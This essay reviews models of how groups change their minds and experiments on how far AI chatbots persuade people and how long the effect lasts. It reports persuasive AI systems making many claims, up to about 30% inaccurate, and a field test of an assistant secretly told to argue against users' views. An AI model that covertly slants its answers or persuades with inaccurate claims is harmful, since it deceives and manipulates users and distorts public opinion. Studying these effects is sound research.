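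A defence of slow opinion change can easily become a defence of privilege, because people who do well under existing opinion have an obvious reason to recommend patience to everyone else. Burke, for example, thought that "no discoveries are to be made in morality" at a time when British ships were still carrying enslaved people across the Atlantic. He also defended hereditary seats in parliament and called large landowners the "ballast" of the state. He did say, however, that inheritance left room for improvement.

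Slow opinion change preserves whatever most people currently believe, so it also protects just views once most people accept them. A sudden campaign to bring back the ban on interracial marriage would now meet the same resistance that reformers once faced. Whether this slowness is good depends on whether new opinions tend to be better than old ones, and partly on whether groups that change their minds slowly reach truer beliefs.

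Another reply is that fast opinion change would favour whoever can pay for the most persuasion. This is a good reason to doubt that speed is neutral, but it doesn't show that slowness is fairer. The rich often benefit from existing opinion and can also buy campaigns. If AI made persuasion cheap enough, a tenants' group with no money might gain more from it than a property company that could already afford advertising.

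Slow opinion change could also delay the response to an emergency. The delay seems less serious when everyone can see the threat, since Finns and Swedes changed their minds about NATO within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. It is a bigger problem when the threat grows gradually, as when a region's groundwater falls by a few centimetres a year. There may never be a single event that makes everyone reconsider, and the wells may run dry before opinion catches up.

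### Slow opinion or slow institutions?

Most of the protection in Madison's argument comes from institutions. He designed the Senate for a public that changes its mind quickly, so if the Senate does its job, slow opinion change adds little protection. Slow opinion change would also do little to restrain a government that could act in an afternoon and face the voters four years later. Lawmakers can also set a different delay for each kind of decision, such as a long wait for secession and none for parking charges, but nobody can choose which opinions change slowly.

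Slow institutions can do serious damage too. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, every state had to approve any amendment. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Congress asked the states in 1781 to let it levy a 5% duty on imports, which it needed as security for foreign loans. Rhode Island effectively blocked the proposal. The national government remained dependent on the states for money, and it couldn't reform the system because changing the unanimity rule also required unanimity. The 1787 Constitution was much easier to adapt, but its delays could still protect injustice. In 1846 and 1847, the House of Representatives voted to ban slavery from any land gained from Mexico, and the ban failed in the Senate both times.

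Institutions also depend on opinion. Madison admitted that the Senate couldn't defend even its constitutional powers against a House with the people on its side, unless it won public support through its own good conduct. If voters could turn against the Senate within a month, it might not be able to delay anything for much longer than that. So the second premise, that slowness protects democratic coordination, is most convincing in a narrow form. A democracy can probably cope with fast changes of opinion about taxes or defence, as long as most people still believe that the rules deserve respect and that others will defend them.

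Fast change might also do less harm if people could predict it. Suppose everyone knew that a campaign adds 10 points of support and that half the remaining gain disappears every four months. Parliament could work out that 56% support for the insulation law would fall to 47% in a year, and wait. But a government that understood the pattern could also hold a referendum in the week after its campaign. A predictable lapse in citizens' defence of the basic rules could even be worse than an unexpected one. If citizens reliably tolerated almost anything in the fortnight after a terrorist attack, a ruler who wanted to ban the opposition would know when to do it.

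## Do groups that change their minds slowly reach truer beliefs?

In some computer models, groups that take longer to agree are more likely to agree on the truth. The best-known example is by Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, who adapted a model by the economists Bala and Goyal to study scientists. A group of medical researchers has a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. They know how good the old treatment is, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. The model repeats four steps:

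1. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She records how many of her patients recover.
3. She sees the results of her neighbours, the colleagues she is in contact with.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which calculates how far new evidence should change a probability.

The researchers learn only by testing the new treatment. If they all go back to the old one, they get no more evidence and never discover their mistake.

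Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two test it, and both get slightly disappointing results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds that it is better by two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of about 0.56, so she would keep testing if she had seen nothing else. But her colleague's result lowers them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and she stops. The other three are even more doubtful by then, so the group abandons the new treatment for good. If the new treatment is in fact better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

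Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for each of several group sizes and networks. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of only two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. With ten researchers, complete networks settled on the better treatment in about 89% of runs and rings in about 97%, but the rings took much longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with a larger share of the possible connections tended to reach an answer faster, and their answers were wrong more often.

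He describes the sparse networks as having more "inertia". After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched treatments in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable six-person one. For Anna, in the earlier example, inertia only delayed her arrival at 80, because her friends would stay there however long she took. In Zollman's model, a delay can change where the group ends up, because the researchers who haven't yet given up produce the evidence that corrects everyone else.

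*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2021) describes a real case that Zollman has also used. In the early 20th century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer published a study that convinced most of them that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. He had examined samples from over 1,000 patients, but with a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Warren and Marshall overturned the consensus only in the 1980s. If fewer people had read Palmer's study, more scientists might have kept looking for bacteria. However, it doesn't help much that somebody is still testing the better option if nobody else hears about the results. A Greek doctor named Lykoudis treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with great success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually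 fined him.

### Strong initial beliefs

Groups can also keep testing an option because some members believe in it strongly. Zollman studied this in a later version of the model, which represents each researcher's beliefs as a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely she thinks each possible success rate is. The curve's two parameters work roughly like the numbers of successes and failures she remembers from before the study.

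Suppose the old treatment works 48% of the time and the new one 52%. A researcher with parameters 3 and 3 estimates the new treatment's success rate at 3/6, or 0.50, so she tries it on 30 patients. Only 12 recover. Her new estimate is

(3 + 12) / (3 + 3 + 30) = 15/36 ≈ 0.42

This is below 0.48, so she stops testing, even though the new treatment is better. A result this bad or worse would happen about 13% of the time. A more optimistic colleague with parameters 6 and 4 starts at 0.60, but after seeing the same 30 patients, her estimate falls to 18/40, or 0.45, and she stops too. If everyone sees the same unlucky run and stops testing, no one will collect the data that could correct the error.

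Now suppose one researcher has parameters 300 and 300. She also starts at 0.50, but 12 recoveries in 30 patients lower her estimate only to 312/630, about 0.495, and she keeps testing. Writers on these models often call such people stubborn, but unlike Anna, who gave her original opinion half the weight forever, this researcher gives her initial belief less weight as patients accumulate. After 6,000 patients, 52% of whom recovered, her estimate would be about 0.518.

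Strong beliefs become a problem when people also hear little from one another. A sceptic with parameters 270 and 330 puts the new treatment's success rate at 0.45. If the results she sees match the true rate of 0.52, she needs to see more than 450 patients before her estimate rises above 0.48. If she hears from nine colleagues who each test 30 patients a round, she changes her mind after two rounds. If she hears from only one, it takes sixteen rounds, and if that colleague is also a sceptic, she may see no results. In Zollman's simulations with the strongest initial beliefs, complete networks were by far the most reliable, while many sparse ones still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

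Zollman concluded that groups need transient diversity, meaning that people try different options for long enough to test them properly and then stop. Wu and O'Connor list several other ways to produce this diversity, including confirmation bias (paying more attention to evidence that fits what one already thinks) and funding for research that looks unpromising. They add that whatever makes these groups more accurate generally also makes them slower, and that the delay can do harm. For example, a doctor who keeps testing the theory that cigarettes are healthy will injure patients.

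### When slowness stops helping

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings and found that sparse networks helped only when the problem was hard. In the original simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and had disappeared at 52.5%. Sparse networks helped more when researchers treated fewer patients per round, because small samples are more often misleading.

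Large groups also had less to gain. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, complete networks got the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Rings got it right every time but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

When the problem is hard because the two options are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little damage. A treatment that works 50% of the time instead of 50.1% fails one extra patient in a thousand. Slowness helps more when the options differ a lot but the evidence is scarce or misleading, as with ulcers. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding results from scientists. A group can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, or encourage some members to keep exploring, while everyone still sees all the results.

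Wu has found another remedy, using a model with far more than two options. Each solution to a problem is a string of 20 zeros and ones, and its score depends on how the digits work together. An agent who improves a solution one digit at a time can get stuck where no single change helps, even though a much better solution exists. Wu compared two communities of 100 agents. In one, agents regularly copied the best solution among their neighbours. In the other, they copied a randomly chosen neighbour with a better solution than their own. Agents tried changing a single digit between rounds of copying and when they had nobody better to copy.

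The agents who copied the best solution did better at first, but those who copied any solution better than their own usually ended up with higher scores. These agents spread out over more hills before they agreed on one. Copying any better solution worked even in well-connected groups, so nobody had to hide information, and no agent ever switched to a worse solution. It worked less reliably when agents copied every round, because they had too little time to explore each hill. In mixed groups, the agents who copied the best solution benefited from the others' exploration without doing their share, so Wu suggests that explorers may need funding or a taste for trying things out.

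### Experiments with people

Experiments on human groups have produced conflicting results. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a complex problem. Groups in networks that spread information quickly did better, even though this type of problem should have favoured slower networks.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite with 180 people trained in statistics. They ran eight pairs of competitions to build the best predictive model from a set of variables. In one competition, participants chose among 14 variables to predict a company's weekly sales, which allowed 16,384 possible models. In each pair, members of a well-connected group saw the four best solutions from their whole group, while members of a sparse group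 saw only the solutions of four neighbours. After one round, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69% better, because most members had immediately copied the leader. But after 15 rounds, the sparse groups had found the better solution in all eight pairs. In four pairs, they found the best possible solution, which no well-connected group did. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the well-connected groups all explored around the same solution.

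The conflict may come from how people copy one another. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results in simulations. Sparse networks did better when agents copied the most successful person they saw, and well-connected ones did better when agents copied the most common solution among a few contacts. Copying the most common solution is slower because a new idea needs several supporters before it spreads, so groups that do this can share information widely without quickly settling on the same answer. Mason and Watts's participants were especially likely to copy a solution that several of their contacts shared, but Brackbill and Centola showed people a leader board and returned them to their previous solution if they tried something worse. The explanation fits both experiments, though nobody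 knows exactly which rules the participants followed.

Following the crowd can also lead a group to settle on a worse option. In an online experiment with 699 people, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland found that people copied more when the task was hard, and more still in larger groups. Large groups facing a hard task were therefore likely to herd on one option, whether or not it was the best. If citizens behave similarly, they may copy most on complicated questions, where a variety of views would help most.

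### What carries over to politics

The researchers in Zollman's model need to stay diverse because when they give up on a treatment, they stop producing evidence about it. Voters rarely test policies themselves, and a lot of political evidence reaches them whatever they believe. Unemployment figures, for example, come out every month even if everyone has made up their mind about the government. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) distinguishes models in which information arrives on its own from models in which people have to search for it, and the benefits of diversity described here come from search. News about Russia would have kept reaching Finns in 2022 whether or not they supported NATO membership, so Zollman's model gives no reason to think they would have judged better by changing their minds more slowly.

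The model fits governments better, because they do test policies. Suppose twenty towns are considering free buses and three try them, but a drivers' strike ruins the first year's figures. If all twenty councils read the same discouraging report and drop the idea, nobody will learn whether it works. A few councils that missed the report, or that strongly believe in free buses, could keep the trials going. National opinion could change quickly without harming this process, as long as some councils continued their trials. But councillors who want to be re-elected might all cancel them at the same time.

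The model also assumes that there is a right answer. Whether a law on insulation lowers heating bills is a factual question, and a trial could help to answer it. How much of the cost landlords should pay is mostly a question of values, so more trials wouldn't settle it, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a public that changes its mind more slowly to be more accurate. Many models of political influence contain no true answer, so they can predict where opinions will end up but not whether those opinions will be right.

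The researchers in Zollman's model report their results honestly, whereas political campaigners choose which facts to mention. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations by Holman and Bruner in which well-connected groups did better than sparse ones when biased agents tried to win the others over. This is an important limit on applying Zollman's result to AI persuasion, since cutting people off from one another could leave some of them hearing mainly from the persuader.

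Real electorates may already combine strong beliefs with poor communication, the combination that stopped Zollman's groups from agreeing. The American panels suggest that most people return to settled views, and many pay little attention to political news. In that case, slower opinion change would only prolong their mistakes. More contact between people who disagree might help, but Zollman found in two further models that such contact doesn't always help groups agree or reach the truth (*Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, 2012).

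Slowness also doesn't improve accuracy if everyone relies on the same evidence. If a whole country reads one misleading report and takes a year to believe it, the country still ends up wrong. In the experiments, the successful groups had people working on different solutions at the same time. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer that groups can do better by communicating intermittently than constantly, because the breaks let people explore independently again.

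AI could reduce this variety without making anyone change their mind faster. If most people asked the same chatbot whether free buses work, they would get much the same reading of the evidence, including any mistakes in it. They would be like researchers in a complete network, even if they never spoke to one another. Making the chatbot less persuasive would slow the spread of a mistake, but people would be more likely to notice the mistake if some of them got their information elsewhere.

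## How far can a conversation with AI move an opinion, and does the change last?

The best evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation comes from experiments in which AI systems beat elite debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were typing to a human or an AI.

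The researchers also sought strong human opponents. Besides 132 ordinary people, they recruited the best 87 of 1,154 contestants in a three-week knockout tournament, 56 debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose which proposals to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 similar conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

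| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, while the AI systems averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments.

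Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. These figures seem more dramatic than 13.9 points because they include everyone who crossed the middle of the scale, even if their opinion moved only slightly.

### More words, more claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the AI systems write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. These systems tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

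So the AI systems were more persuasive than a trained debater because they could fit far more into the same conversation, not because they were noticeably better at writing 50 persuasive words. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

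The researchers randomised who talked to the slowed AI but not the number of claims, so something else that goes with a high number might be persuading people. People also enjoyed the slowed conversations less and felt less understood, but their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far, which fits the idea that information matters most.

Extra claims could persuade people in several ways. Each might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. In both cases people are responding to reasons, though they will still go wrong if the reasons are false. But people might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. An AI system could then gain support for a proposal just by writing more, even if the evidence were no better. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell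 which explanation is right.

The experiments also suited the AI's strengths. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. Most people speak much faster than they type, so the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation. It might also be smaller against a friend or a family doctor, since the human persuaders were all strangers to their partners.

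### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Earlier experiments, published in *Science*, had already suggested that information helps make AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening). Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

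Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, despite being the same size, because OpenAI had given them different additional training. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Sending that reply raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get much of the effect without the most advanced AI.

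The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. The researchers estimated that an AI system combining the best methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system they tested. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. Perhaps a model that makes so many claims runs out of accurate ones. People still hear the inaccurate claims, though, and in other experiments AI has talked people into conspiracy theories.

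Conversation also seems to make AI more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may not conflict, since the advantage in the first was only 3 to 4 points, which is easy to miss without a very large sample.

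### Candidates and ballot questions

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a British policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could shift views of candidates ahead of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates, then rated the candidates against each other on a 100-point scale. In the American experiment, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Kamala Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

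These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13.9 points for British policy, because they measure the gap between two groups that chatbots had pushed in opposite directions. Each chatbot probably accounts for only part of that gap. News reports often cite a different result from the American experiment, in which the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Bailey and Torres (2025) describe this as roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Even so, most of those voters presumably still preferred Trump.

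Lin and colleagues found much larger effects in a smaller experiment, with about 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without a strong view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for Yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued for No. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards Yes, compared with similar people who had a control conversation. Ordinary campaigns also have larger effects on ballot measures than on well-known candidates.

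In the Canadian and Polish elections, the researchers also tested whether facts matter by randomly choosing some of the chatbots and telling them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Because the researchers chose the chatbots at random, this result is stronger evidence than the correlation between claims and persuasion.

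### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all participants the same questions again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people answered, a median of ten months after their conversation. For the conversations with follow-up answers, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This means 14% of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

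The two numbers for AI allow a rough estimate of how quickly persuasion fades. If the half-life is h months, then after t months

remaining effect = 12.9 × (1/2)^(t/h)

This equals 1.9 after ten months if h is about 3.6 months. The confidence interval for the later measurement is consistent with a half-life of about 2 to 5 months. A half-life of 3.6 months is close to the four months in the insulation law example, and far longer than the four days Hill and colleagues estimated for presidential advertising.

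However, the effect probably doesn't fade at such a steady rate. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of it should remain after one month. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and only 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If the newer models' effects fade in a similar way, more than half of the change disappears in the first month and the rest fades slowly. A persuader who wanted to win a referendum would then do best to hold the conversations in the last few days before the vote.

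The American election experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of each person's immediate change in candidate preference remained more than a month later. This figure comes from comparing people's later changes with their earlier ones. When the researchers compared the two randomly assigned groups, the remaining difference in preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

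Most people drift back towards their old opinions after one conversation with an AI system, as we would expect from the American panels. The 1.9 points that remain could be a lasting change in belief or could still be fading. Another measurement after two years would help to show which.

The AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect did, although some psychologists would expect AI persuasion to fade especially fast because rapid, long messages leave people little time to think. But the estimate for humans is too uncertain to conclude that AI persuasion keeps a larger share of its effect.

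### Do repeated conversations add up?

People who use chatbots every day could have many conversations about politics. Suppose somebody talks to a persuasive AI system once a month about the same proposal. Each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 83% of the accumulated effect remains when the next one begins. In the long run, the total just after each conversation would be

12.9 × (1 + 0.826 + 0.826² + …) = 12.9 / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points

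Someone who started at 40 on the 100-point scale would end up at 114, which is impossible. Faster fading at first doesn't help much. If 40% of each conversation's effect remains after a month and the rest fades slowly enough to leave 1.9 points after ten months, the total shift is still about 62 points. The implausible assumption is that a tenth conversation has as much effect as the first.

Each conversation might instead close part of the gap between a person's current opinion and full agreement. For someone at 40, the gap is 60 points, and the first conversation closes 21.5% of it, or about 13 points. With the same 3.6-month half-life, monthly conversations would bring this person to about 77, a gain of 37 points. Or later conversations might only remind people of what they heard in the first, in which case the effect would return to about 13 points each month and never go higher.

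So the same follow-up result is compatible with long-run effects of 13, 37 or 74 points, depending on what repetition does. A 13-point change would be modest, but a 37-point change could turn a committed opponent into a supporter for as long as the conversations continued. Finding out which effect is right would require an experiment that repeats conversations on the same issue. Many people took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments several times, but within each experiment they discussed a different proposal each time. In the earlier study of climate messages, three messages were no more persuasive than one, but their effect lasted longer, which suggests that repetition does more to maintain an effect than to enlarge it. However, those were written messages, and an AI system can bring new arguments to each conversation.

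Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied repeated conversations in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept to one subject, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every session, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were by their initial arguments, and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their answers typically moved by only about 10 points from one session to the next, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so.

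Talk2AI is weak evidence against the idea that persuasion might simply add up, lowering conviction week after week. People first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the ratings don't measure that conversation's effect. The experiment also compared AI models with one another, not with a neutral conversation. And the website offered ready-made replies challenging the AI's arguments, which may have made people harder to persuade. Carrillo and colleagues call the stability of people's answers "inertia", but stubbornness would produce the same pattern.

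The title of their paper also claims more than the data show. People who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion, as did more agreeable and extraverted people. But people who trust AI may just be more willing to say that it influenced them. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments measured opinions before and after, and found that AI was more persuasive than humans in almost every group they examined.

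### Volunteers and polite answers

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid them about £12 an hour. Of the 2,545 people invited to take part in Talk2AI, only 814 completed all four conversations. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested in AI.

Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fixed payment, but they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes on average, which suggests that the conversations weren't only a chore. They had already signed up for a study, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that most people would keep up demanding political discussions with AI in ordinary life. People who never volunteer for studies might be easier to persuade if a chatbot got them talking. In the 2026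 experiments, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Participants may also give the answers they think a researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control conversation doesn't remove this problem, because someone who has chatted about a neutral topic doesn't know which way the researcher hopes they will move. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that changes lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness. Their reply is a good defence of the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could still have been polite agreement. Politeness can't easily explain why the AI changed opinions more than humans did, since people had just as much reason to be polite to a human.

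The effect may also depend on what participants know about the chatbot. In the election experiments, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). But according to the supplement to Lin and colleagues' paper, the researchers described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. If the supplement is right, people may have trusted these chatbots more than they would trust one that openly belonged to a campaign.

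Around 30% of the people in the policy experiments didn't return for the ten-month follow-up, and the researchers hadn't registered a plan for it in advance. But similar shares returned after AI and human conversations, and the AI's remaining lead held up in several checks that accounted for the missing answers.

### From opinions to actions

Someone can agree with a cause without doing anything for it. In the last of the 2026 experiments, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more.

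The bonus was a small windfall, so the result may not apply to people's own savings or to monthly donations. Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the fact-heavy conversations that are best at changing opinions did less to make people act politically. So for the donations, they told the AI to focus on what a gift would achieve.

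About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. Save the Children still kept the original donations, so fading matters less for a single action, such as a donation or a vote, than for an opinion.

None of these experiments recorded how people actually voted, but Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, the share choosing Mark Carney's Liberals was 8.4 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot than among those who had talked to its opponent. In the United States, the equivalent difference for Harris was 3.1 points. The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote, but the Canadian ones had no clear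 effect on this. People may not do what they tell a survey they will do, especially if the election is two months away.

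## Does AI persuasion reach whole electorates?

A chatbot that moves each person it talks to by 13 points can still leave an election almost unchanged if few voters talk to it. We can roughly estimate its effect on a whole population like this:

change in the total ≈ share of people reached × average effect × share that persists − what opponents win back

The table works through three cases. It assumes that people vote straight after the conversations, so nothing has faded, and that no opponent replies.

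| Case | Share reached | Average effect (points) | Change in the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign chatbot texts voters, and 1.7% reply | 1.7% | 13 | 0.2 |
| Half of all adults have one full persuasive conversation | 50% | 13 | 6.5 |
| Half of all adults use a covertly slanted assistant | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

The 1.7% is a real response rate from a 2026 campaign, and 13 points is about what AI systems achieved against elite debaters. Nothing like the second case has ever happened. If it did, the 6.5 points would shrink to 0.9 after ten months if only 14% of the effect remained, as in those experiments. An opponent who held equally good conversations with 40% of adults would win back 5.2 points, leaving 1.3 of the original 6.5.

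These points are steps on a scale of agreement, not votes. The same change in agreement might win far fewer votes for a well-known candidate than for an unfamiliar proposal, because more people probably start near the middle on the proposal. The formula also leaves out anyone who hears the argument second-hand from a friend.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The third case relies on the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the best evidence so far about AI persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot platform with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group kept an ordinary assistant for eight weeks. The second used one secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever it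 could do so naturally, at most once per conversation. The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the second group had encountered an argument after five weeks. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics to talk about, which raised the share to 60%. In total, the covert assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. It would have had fewer chances to argue about abortion or immigration, which came up in only 0.04% and 0.3% of conversations.

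The covert assistant moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The first figure is barely distinguishable from zero. The 1-point effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month is even less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. So the 0.5 points in the table could be anything from slightly below zero to about 1.9.

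Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, their opinions shifted by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may have faded by the final survey, since it seemed larger among people who had given the assistant a chance to make the argument in the previous day. Somebody who wants help with a household budget also probably doesn't think very hard about a passing remark on basic income.

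Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to discuss politics probably overstate the danger to democracy. A company that wanted a large effect would have to argue more openly, which users and regulators would be more likely to notice. Users already found the covert assistant slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

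The effect could differ outside the experiment. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive subject. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but people may use the same assistant for years. A company could also train a model to be persuasive instead of just giving it instructions, and would push everyone in the same direction, which the experiment didn't do. Most importantly, the assistant raised the subject itself, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone asks for political advice and gets a slanted answer.

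### What campaigns did in 2026

Campaigns spent $187 million on promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The true amount may be higher, because researchers can only count the ads they identify. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), for example, described its early September count of 164 ads as a minimum. Most of the AI campaign videos had no label identifying them as AI-generated, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

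Viewers can't ask questions of an AI-generated ad or get answers to their objections, though, so we can learn little about its effect from the experiments on conversation. AI may also have made the videos cheaper to produce, but the campaigns spent this money on getting people to see them.

Campaign text messages came closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that could hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day, recording what people cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi in West Virginia was one of the candidates who used them. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in political texting expected AI to revolutionize their field, while others thought it couldn't improve a limited and annoying tool.

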